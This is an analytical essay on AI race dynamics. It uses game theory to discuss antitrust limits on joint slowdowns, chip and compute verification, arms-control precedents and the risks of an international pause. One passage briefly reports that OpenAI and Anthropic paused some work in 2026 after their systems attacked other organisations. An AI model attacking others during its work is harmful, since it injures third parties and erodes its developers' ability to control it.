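As of 2 December 2026, there was no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). States can act first, though the White House has resisted. It told Utah's Senate leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

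Congress is also arguing over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act originally would have overridden state laws on its main subjects, but according to a revised summary in November, it would let more protective ones stand. Companies dislike following many different rules, but for the race between them, it matters more that each rule covers every competitor. A state law can do this by applying to every company that does business in the state.

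American law does not bind Chinese developers. If the two governments are in a stag hunt, Beijing may be reassured to see American companies obey a legal limit on the pace of AI development. If Beijing is in deadlock, the limit slows only the American companies.

### Pledges that wait for other signatures

Players without a common government can still make pledges that bind only once enough others have signed. In the ten-developer example, a developer that holds back alone gets −6.5. It can avoid that loss by promising to hold back only when all ten have made the same promise. If any of the other nine refuses, everyone keeps racing and it gets 0, the same as if it had not signed. If all nine have signed, its own signature raises its payoff from 0 to 7.

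The hard part is choosing how many signatures to require. With a threshold of ten, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal blocks the pledge. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing, all ten sign only 35 per cent of the time. With a threshold of eight, the chance of success rises to 93 per cent, but a developer that expects eight others to sign does better by staying out (a payoff of 8) than by joining (5.5).

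Treaties use such thresholds too. The Montreal Protocol required eleven ratifications from parties that together consumed at least two-thirds of the chemicals it restricted, and it took effect in 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and still isn't in force, 30 years after it opened for signature.

A conditional pledge ensures that no signatory has to start alone, but it doesn't stop signatories from cheating later. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of the ten developers could raise its payoff from 7 to 9 by secretly breaking the pledge, so the group would also need inspections and penalties. In the stag hunt, a developer has no reason to break the pledge unless it suspects that another will.

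Anthropic's 2026 policy contains another kind of conditional commitment, which depends on how well its competitors protect their models. Two companies with the same commitment could each wait for the other to improve its protections. A common start date would solve this. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That falls well short of a promise to slow down on a given day, and such a promise could be illegal.

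### When is a slowdown a cartel?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

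The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, in which case even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save the agreement. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. A company may also slow down on its own, or because a law requires it to. Antitrust law therefore leaves room for many kinds of safety work, but it creates an especially high risk for companies that promise to slow down if the others do, which is the promise players in a stag hunt most need.

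Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Their complaint, filed six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, treats the essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. It cites his remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. As Stan notes, it doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Players in a stag hunt can reassure each other through public statements, but the plaintiffs use those statements as proof of a conspiracy. These are only allegations, and a court may reject them.

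David Sacks made the cartel charge in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission because they have a duopoly at the frontier. He said slowing down would also serve their own interests, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability and customers dislike unpredictable models. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

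In game-theoretic terms, Sacks is saying that the two companies are in harmony. If he is right, each should stop without waiting for the other. But a company that would stop only if its rival did can't follow his advice safely, even in a duopoly. His post also says "the easiest way" to avoid building superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it. Section 1 covers such agreements between competitors.

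Liability may not produce harmony either. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a disaster that costs $10 trillion, so it would bear at most a tenth of the harm. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

The companies' interests give critics a better reason for suspicion. A race can be a prisoner's dilemma for companies even if AI is perfectly safe, because each spends heavily just to keep up with the others. A joint slowdown would then raise their profits and leave customers with worse products. The companies' payoffs can therefore look the same in a cartel and in a genuine safety agreement. Telling the two apart requires looking at the effects on everyone else, especially whether the reduction in a real danger outweighs the harm to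 customers.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect companies like Anthropic from new competitors that can't afford to comply. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing's 737 Max as a warning, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

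Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's reply that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Amodei prefers a law that covers all the frontier companies, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. Such a law would answer the objection to self-policing, but it could still favour incumbents. A threshold like the FRONTIER Act's helps by exempting small developers until they train a very large model. An agreement would also look less like a cartel if it excluded prices and ended automatically once an independent body found that safeguards had caught up.

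In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether safety agreements needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a congressional exemption from antitrust law, and one noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about a government challenge but wouldn't stop consumers from suing.

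One of the experts doubted that agencies could approve a slowdown by weighing safety against lost competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering endangered the public. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* still sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

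### What inspectors could see

Whether companies act under a law or a pledge, others need to be able to check that they comply. Tracking advanced chips is a good place to start because, as Carlsmith notes, frontier AI needs large numbers of them from a very specific supply chain. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold in about 29 days, while 1,000 would take nearly eight years. An inspector who can account for most of the chips can rule out a secret training run large enough to reach the threshold. This check will be less useful once better methods let developers build equally dangerous systems with less computing.

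Inspectors could check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The check fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine, and it can't show what the chip is computing.

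Congress is considering a Chip Security Act, which in its 2025 form would have required exported advanced chips to have some way to verify their location. It is one of three chip bills that Amodei supports, according to Mowshowitz. The current controls depend heavily on what buyers say. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

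Inspectors can do more than count a data centre's chips. Its electricity use shows roughly how hard the chips are working, and random checks could show what some of them are doing. Suppose a company uses 10 per cent of its chips for a forbidden project, and inspectors can recognise the project on any chip they examine. If they check 20 chips at random, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding it. If the project uses only 1 per cent of the chips, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and they would need to check about 210 chips to have an 88 per cent chance again. Random inspection is therefore much better at finding large training runs than small experiments. It also misses any data centre that nobody has declared.

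Evaluators inside a company can check things that can't be learned from its chips. For example, a waiting period restricts how a developer uses a model. An evaluator would have to read internal records or talk to staff to find out whether researchers were using that model to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. As described above, several evaluators have started work, though on narrower terms than Altman promised.

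Even with full access, evaluators can't see a project that the company runs elsewhere, and their reports do little to reassure rivals who don't trust them. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". The American Conservative points out that METR gets some of its money from a philanthropy whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, though it acknowledges that METR says it takes none from AI companies. Governments could license evaluators, as Amodei suggests for testing organisations, or companies could let their rivals help choose them. Embedding outsiders would be far harder between states, because the access an inspector needs to confirm a pause would also help a spy steal a model.

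### Sharing the prize

Players have less reason to race if the loser also gains from the winner's success. In the earlier example from the RAND model, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. Accelerating alone adds 24 to a country's expected benefits, which exceeds the shared harm of 10, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the winner promises to give the loser 25, the two prizes become 75 and 45, and the gain from accelerating alone falls to 9. The game is then a stag hunt, but each player needs to be 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back. A transfer of 30 reduces that to 60 per cent.

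If the winner shared money or cheap access to finished services, losing would be less harmful and dangerous technology would not spread, whereas sharing a model's weights could create another developer that nobody can control. Money is a poor substitute for military security, though, and no share of revenue can guarantee a state's autonomy.

The main problem with gain-sharing is that the winner might not keep its promise to share. Courts can enforce a company's contract, but a state with a decisive military advantage could ignore its commitments. The players could share ownership before anyone wins, for instance through the single global project that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses. Competing companies would raise new antitrust questions if they bought large stakes in one another. Gain-sharing between states remains a proposal. Aschenbrenner would offer rivals a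 share of the benefits only after the alliance he proposes had built a commanding lead, so the offer would do little to calm the race before then.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose Washington and Beijing both have the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table: 5 if both hold back, 4 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They are then in a stag hunt. But if Washington mistakes it for a prisoner's dilemma, both end up racing and each gets 2 instead of the 5 they could have had under an agreement that neither would have wanted to break.

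If Beijing has deadlock preferences, it will race whatever Washington does. If Washington mistakes the game for a stag hunt and holds back, it gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 2 it would get by racing.

With these payoffs, Washington loses 3 if it misses an agreement and 2 if it holds back while Beijing races. If Beijing will see Washington's choice and respond, Washington should hold back when it is more than 40 per cent sure that Beijing is a stag hunter. But if holding back alone were worth −10, Washington would lose 12 by misjudging Beijing this way, and would need to be more than 80 per cent sure. People who fear defeat and people who fear a missed agreement can therefore both be reasoning correctly from different payoffs.

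Washington can also arrange to lose less if it is wrong about Beijing. It can pause briefly, check whether Beijing follows, and resume if it doesn't. If a failed attempt leaves Washington with a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, trying is worthwhile when the chance that Beijing is a stag hunter is above about 14 per cent. This works only if Washington learns whether Beijing has paused before losing much of its lead, so verification is valuable even to a government that expects Beijing not to pause.

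Lifland proposes something similar on a larger scale. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he sees no way to get the risk very low without China's cooperation.

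Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would slow development only as far as America's lead allows, while keeping chips from China and pursuing an agreement. If a year or two of extra safety research would be enough, as he hopes, his plan exposes the United States to less risk than Lifland's. Otherwise, it uses up the lead and leaves the problem unsolved.

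Confusing chicken with a stag hunt can do just as much harm. A government that convincingly vows never to slow down may force its rival to yield in chicken, but in a stag hunt the same vow removes the rival's only reason to hold back, so both will race.

### Policies for an uncertain game

Since nobody knows the payoffs, policies that help in several games, such as independent testing and incident reporting, are especially valuable. In a stag hunt, they assure players that others are cooperating, and in a prisoner's dilemma, they help regulators find the companies they should penalise. In a harmony game, they could show players that stopping is in their own interest, and in deadlock, they might persuade a player that the danger is real. A crisis channel is cheap and useful in every game, even to players determined to race.

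A domestic law that binds every frontier developer works whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If they are in deadlock, they will lobby against it, but it can still protect people whose losses the companies ignore. It is also useful to prepare to stop, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". A government that has already written the rules and trained the inspectors can act quickly if new evidence changes its view of the danger, and it doesn't have to slow anyone down until then.

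The case for chip export controls depends much more on which game the rival is playing. If the rival is in deadlock and would race whatever the other side did, the controls protect the side that holds back and give it more time. A rival that would have cooperated may see them as proof that Washington intends to win, and put more effort into making its own chips. A government that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. A rival in a stag hunt would have good reason to accept, because it wants proof that both sides are holding back. A rival racing in secret would have to weigh the extra chips against the risk of getting caught.

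## Does the difficulty of coordination show that it is impossible?

A government that offers to relax chip controls in return for inspections must think its rival might keep the bargain. Many people doubt that rivals would keep any agreement to restrain AI. Their argument usually has four premises:

1. Every company or state that could build dangerous AI has to take part.
2. Each of them gains by defecting, whatever the others do.
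3. Nobody can detect defection in time to respond.
4. Nobody can enforce an agreement on all of them.

They conclude that coordination is impossible.

Dasdan defends a more formal version. He lists five conditions for a "structural tragedy": several independent players, a choice that harms the others, a dominant strategy of defecting, an outcome worse for everyone than joint cooperation, and obstacles to enforcement. He finds all five in AI development and concludes that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. He also scores the severity of each condition and combines the scores into an index, which is about 3,981 for AI, or about 1,000 if developers discount the risk of extinction. The scores are his own judgements, so the index mostly reflects his pessimism.

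### Which premises depend on the game?

The premise that a player gains by defecting, whatever the others do, depends on how that player ranks the possible outcomes. The other three premises are claims about technology and politics, and better inspections or a new competitor could change whether they hold.

Dasdan argues that winning a race has a negative expected value, because a hurried winner will probably deploy an unsafe system. But he also says that a developer whose rivals hold back gains a decisive advantage by accelerating. If winning has a negative expected value, that developer would do better to hold back too, and the game is a stag hunt. He could reply that a developer without active rivals has time to be careful, but it would then no longer be racing.

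Players can all prefer joint restraint to a race when each would still take the risk even if the others held back. In the earlier example, where the winner gains 10, the loser loses 4 and each player loses 10 if doom occurs, this happens when the chance of doom is between 23 and 50 per cent. Anyone who says that defecting is always the better choice for each player has to show that the real figures fall within such a range.

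Racing alone may also provoke other states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that America's adversaries may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see its AI development as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If they are right, a payoff table that ignores the rival's reaction overstates the payoff from racing alone.

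Coordination also does not require everyone to take part. A state that would need ten years to reach the frontier can stay out of a three-year agreement without ruining it.

Rivals can also sometimes restrain each other without an enforcer. But the best reason to think an agreement on AI would be harder to keep than most is still that one party might cheat and win outright before the others respond.

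### Impossible, hard to reach or unlikely

If the four premises are true and stay true, no stable agreement exists, because each party would gain by breaking it. In a stag hunt, a stable agreement exists but may be hard to reach, because each party will stop only if it is assured that the others will too. A forecast that an agreement is unlikely could be correct even if the agreement would be stable once it started.

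Carlsmith suspects that many people who worry about AI safety are sceptical of efforts at restraint mainly because they think such efforts "will never work". That forecast may be right, but it doesn't follow that nobody should try.

An agreement also doesn't have to last forever. If researchers need three years to make the next generation of systems safe, an agreement that collapses after five may have lasted long enough.

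Suppose that an agreement needs American support, Chinese support, workable inspections and no hold-out near the frontier, and that each condition has a 50 per cent chance of being met. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four are met is about 6 per cent. But one event could affect them all. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a frightening accident, and that each condition has a 90 per cent chance of being met if the accident happens and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all four are met rises to about 15 per cent.

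Carlsmith thinks people rely too much on the present political climate when they judge what is feasible, because attitudes may change drastically as AI starts to transform people's lives. He borrows a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global halt to the development of superintelligence and point out that the Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people in the Second World War. The comparison shows how much governments can do when they are frightened enough, but the Allies were fighting an enemy that had already attacked them. An AI agreement would require enemies to cooperate before the disaster happened.

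### What stops the people in charge?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination difficult for the few people whose agreement matters most. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and have said that AI could be extremely dangerous. She asks whether they would really fail to win over the other people they needed, or to work out how to check compliance, if they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause.

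Any such pause would also need the cooperation of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Grace asks whether the problem is that nobody can reach him, that he wouldn't respond to reason or incentives, or that the others have nothing he wants. She doesn't feel that the four executives are "bringing their A game to this", even though, as she points out, they are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances.

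Her questions make it harder to blame "game theory" without naming an obstacle, though they don't prove that a pause is feasible. One plausible obstacle is that the executives' power depends partly on continued progress. Investors supply money and researchers stay because they expect the company to advance. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Staff and investors might put similar pressure on a chief executive who announced a long pause.

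This obstacle is smaller for Musk, who has more control over his company, although he still needs outside capital. It is smallest for Xi, whom pessimists often consider the hardest to persuade, because his position doesn't depend on beating OpenAI.

Another obstacle is that some leaders may not believe in the risk they warn about in public. Investors can take a warning that a product could end the world as a sign that it is powerful. Other leaders may fear AI but think their own methods will make it safe, and so mainly want their rivals to stop.

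Amodei gave a pessimistic answer in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Quartz, he argued that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. The quick endorsements of his September call for a slower pace suggest that getting the executives to agree in public is as easy as Grace's questions imply, but they didn't settle what anyone would give up.

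### Technologies that people held back

In her 2022 essay, Grace objects to the idea that people always build a technology once it is possible and valuable. She lists technologies that people have delayed or avoided because of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. She writes that the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers in genetic engineering organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

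Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace says nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

Her examples are good evidence against a general law that valuable technology is unstoppable. But the economic and military pressure to build advanced AI is much stronger than the pressure behind most of them. A country that delayed a vaccine didn't fear that a rival would use the vaccine to conquer it, and nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop penicillin in the 1930s.

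Grace also points out that people coordinate without treaties. The whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anyone gains by eating it. People who think Victorian clothes look better still don't wear them, because it would seem odd. If advanced AI is bad even for the person who builds it, spreading accurate information could achieve much of what a treaty would. If it is bad for everyone else but good for its builder, disapproval and local laws might discourage many people from working on it. Neither method is reliable when a few well-funded developers don't share the concern.

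Grace mainly objects to a double standard. People who feared AI spent more than a decade trying to design a safe superintelligence, and they accepted that this was extraordinarily ambitious. Yet many of them dismissed slowing AI down because it would involve coordinating large numbers of people. She thinks it is far from obvious that coordination is the harder task.

Unlike coordination, alignment research doesn't require a rival's consent. But a developer in a close race may not adopt a safe method that slows it down, so technical work can also depend on coordination.

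### What happened when rivals agreed?

Formal agreements and long-standing norms give some idea of when restraint works. The table compares six well-known cases.

| Case | Incentive to cheat | Ease of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Strong, since a larger fleet could decide a war | Easy for battleships, harder for their exact weight | Nearly 15 years of limits, until Japan left |
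| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Strong for states with dangerous enemies, weaker for those with nuclear allies | Moderate, through inspections and intelligence | Nine nuclear states, and several secret programmes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Moderate, since the weapons are hard to control | Very hard, with no routine inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Weak once substitutes existed | Good, through measurements of the atmosphere | Almost complete phase-out of the main chemicals |
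| Human germline editing | Limited, since benefits are uncertain and distant | Hard inside a private laboratory | Very few known births, without a global treaty |
| Climate agreements | Strong, since cutting emissions costs money | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Some national cuts, but rising global emissions |

The Washington treaty is the best evidence that military rivals can limit an important weapon. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped ships and cancelled others. But the competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size and not their number. Japan built some cruisers above the weight limit, announced its withdrawal in 1934, and then secretly built the largest battleships in the world. The naval limits postponed an expensive race for over a decade, though they didn't prevent a later war. A limit on computing power could similarly shift competition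 between AI developers towards better algorithms.

Nuclear weapons spread much less than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Governments started or considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. There were also serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

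The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. An AI agreement would have to restrain the countries that are ahead. Nuclear testing is a closer precedent, because nuclear powers stopped something they were already doing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force, but from 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear explosive. The other nuclear powers already had large arsenals or enough test data, though, so they gave up less by stopping than an AI developer in a close race would.

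The most worrying precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Carlsmith compares this to the difficulty of proving that a state isn't secretly doing research on AI algorithms.

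The Biological Weapons Convention shows that one country can hold back while another cheats. The United States didn't resume its own programme when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. It already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. A government that thought superintelligence would decide a war would be much less likely to hold back after finding a rival's secret project.

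Detection worked well for the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. An unreleased AI model emits nothing that could be detected this way. Producers of ozone-damaging chemicals also had substitutes to sell, so they could comply and stay in business.

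Climate agreements show that detecting defection isn't enough to prevent it. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. These withdrawals were public, but the other members had no strong penalty to impose.

Countries have mostly avoided editing genes that children would inherit, even without a treaty. Grace finds this notable because such editing could make a country more competitive. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. But any national advantage would take decades to appear, and the restraint may not last, since American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

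None of these cases combines military and commercial rewards as large as AI's with research that is as easy to hide. AI resembles naval power in its importance to war, and it resembles biological weapons in that a state could easily conceal some of the work. But frontier AI currently needs chips and data centres that are much easier to find than a biological laboratory. The history therefore gives more support to an agreement on computing power than to one on ideas.

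### What the record can't tell us

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these examples, because writers look for cases that support their own view of restraint. Technologies that nobody built also leave fewer records than famous weapons, so historians may miss many cases of restraint. But some abandoned technologies were useless or too expensive, so giving them up didn't require restraint. Grace herself wonders whether this was true of biological and chemical weapons.

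Governments prefer to sign treaties they would mostly have followed anyway, so high compliance may show that a treaty required little change. One successful treaty disproves the claim that rivals never restrain themselves, but not the narrower claim that they can't do so when cheating is profitable, invisible and potentially decisive.

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI in the worst position on every one. Some of his comparisons are strong. AI has both military and commercial uses, and leading the field brings prestige, unlike using poison gas, which brings disgrace. Others are weaker because he leaves out relevant facts. He describes biological weapons facilities as observable, although the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for years. He also calls AI "fundamentally unverifiable" because it is software, but he overlooks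 the hardware needed to train it.

His main historical test is the Russia-Ukraine war, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite earlier talks about governing such weapons. This shows how quickly restraint can fail in a war. But an uncontrolled AI, unlike a drone, could also harm its maker, and even wartime rivals can hold back when they expect to suffer for escalating. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas but didn't use it against each other on the battlefield, partly because each feared retaliation.

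### Does AI lack what made other problems easier?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most coordination problems get easier with time. When fishers catch too much, the stock shrinks, so cheating brings them less and less. They also meet repeatedly and can punish one another. Eventually a healthy fishery is worth more to each of them than one more season of overfishing, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

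AI may not follow this pattern. Using AI doesn't deplete it, and a leader's advantage may grow. As discussed earlier, a cheat might also win outright, and rivals can hide their progress. *Why AGI is not like climate change* therefore describes the AI race as a "permanent" prisoner's dilemma, although it adds that the prize doesn't have to be real for the dilemma to hold, as long as decision-makers believe it is.

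It also lists conditions that helped stabilise nuclear rivalry but are missing from AI. A country that suffered a nuclear attack could strike back, but the loser of a race to superintelligence might have no way to retaliate. Nuclear tests produce signals that other countries can measure. Diplomats had decades to build nuclear institutions but may have only years for AI. And people disagree about whether an AI would destroy its maker, so the danger deters less than a rival's missiles do.

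These disadvantages are real, but time helped with the other problems less reliably than the comparison suggests. Repeated meetings and visible damage make cooperation easier, but they don't guarantee it. Canada had to close its Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992 because the stock had collapsed, even though the damage had built up over many seasons. Climate diplomats have met for more than thirty years while global emissions have kept rising.

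Damage from AI is also becoming more visible. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their systems attacked other organisations. *Why AGI is not like climate change* itself says that shared evidence of alignment failures could change the game. The dilemma is therefore permanent only if players' beliefs never change, and those beliefs can change without a catastrophe.

### Obstacles to an international pause

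Carlsmith thinks a broad coalition could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, mainly by controlling computing power. He is much less confident about a pause of several decades, because algorithms keep improving.

He cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. The estimate has an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the project with a tenth of the power could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

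A pause would probably slow this progress, because fewer people would work on AI capabilities, with fewer chips for experiments. Automated research could speed it up again. Either way, a government can hide a small research group more easily than a large data centre. Carlsmith points out that surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret research everywhere would itself be frightening. Without such surveillance, each state may continue secret research because it expects the others to, even if all of them fear extinction.

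Resuming development poses another difficulty. A neutral regulator within one country can examine a company's trade secrets without passing them to rivals, but the United States and China have no regulator that both would trust to do this. If Chinese experts examined an American system closely enough to approve it, the US government would worry that they were also learning how to build it.

The leading country could share its methods openly, but it would lose much of its advantage, and secret projects elsewhere might benefit. The parties could instead refuse to approve any new system. That would make cheating easier to define but turn the pause into an indefinite ban, which fewer countries are likely to accept. Carlsmith hopes that neutral evaluators or AI tools for checking systems might offer a middle option, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

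An agreement also has to survive a government that changes its mind and expels the inspectors. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres in places that are vulnerable to attack, so that other countries could destroy them if cooperation failed. This would make promises more credible but would also increase the risk of war.

### What success could cost

A successful agreement might still do harm, and Carlsmith worries most that it could concentrate power. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without owning an airline, but under an international agreement it may be harder to separate approving AI from building it. If governments merged their projects or let one dominant country enforce the rules, whoever was in control could have enormous power over everyone else.

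An unrestrained race can also concentrate power by leaving one company or state far ahead. A slowdown might give people time to build checks on whoever leads. Carlsmith suggests dividing authority among independent bodies, requiring openness and setting an expiry date. He doesn't claim to know whether restraint would make concentrated power more or less likely overall.

He also thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. This could happen if democracies regulated themselves while their rivals didn't, or if an agreement gave their rivals time to catch up. A permanent dictatorship armed with advanced AI would be a terrible outcome even if humanity survived. How much weight this risk deserves depends partly on whether anyone could control such an AI.

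Delay has downsides even in a perfectly run pause. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent that something other than AI will destroy civilisation. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay must cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today and to future generations.

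Carlsmith expects the first few years of delay to pass this test easily if the initial risk is fairly high. For a person who puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent, even removing it entirely might not justify a long wait. He also discusses work by Nick Bostrom, who considers only people alive today and concludes that they would generally benefit from short delays at most.

### An attempt that may fail

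Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent. A serious attempt at an international agreement has a 10 per cent chance of success, which would cut the risk to 10 per cent. On average, the attempt would lower the risk by a tenth of 10 percentage points, or one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the attempt would save 80 million lives on average, even though it would probably fail.

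That figure is right only if failure does no harm. If a failed attempt raised the risk from 20 to 21 per cent, perhaps because a careless developer took the lead, the possibility of failure would add 0.9 percentage points to the risk on average. The attempt would then reduce the risk by only 0.1 points overall. If failure raised the risk to 22 per cent, trying would increase the risk on average. The break-even point is an increase of about 1.1 percentage points.

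How much a country loses from a failed attempt at coordination therefore depends largely on how it tries. If it negotiates first and stops development only when its rival does, it may lose little more than its diplomats' time, unless the rival cheats in secret.

The calculation should also include the harms of success. Suppose a successful agreement created a 4 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship, which would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Success would then be worth 8 percentage points instead of 10, and the attempt would be worth 0.8 points instead of 1, before subtracting any harm from a failed attempt.

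People also have to weigh an attempt at coordination against other uses of their effort. If the same people and money could reduce the risk by two percentage points through safety research, the research is the better choice. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety research to pursue it. A diplomat and a machine-learning researcher can't easily swap jobs, and each one's work may be more useful if the other succeeds.

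Delaying an attempt at coordination could make it less likely to succeed. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could make later restraint much harder or effectively impossible. If such changes cut the chance of success from 10 to 5 per cent over two years, waiting would halve the value of trying. A serious accident in the meantime might make governments more willing to cooperate, but by then they might have to restrain many more developers.
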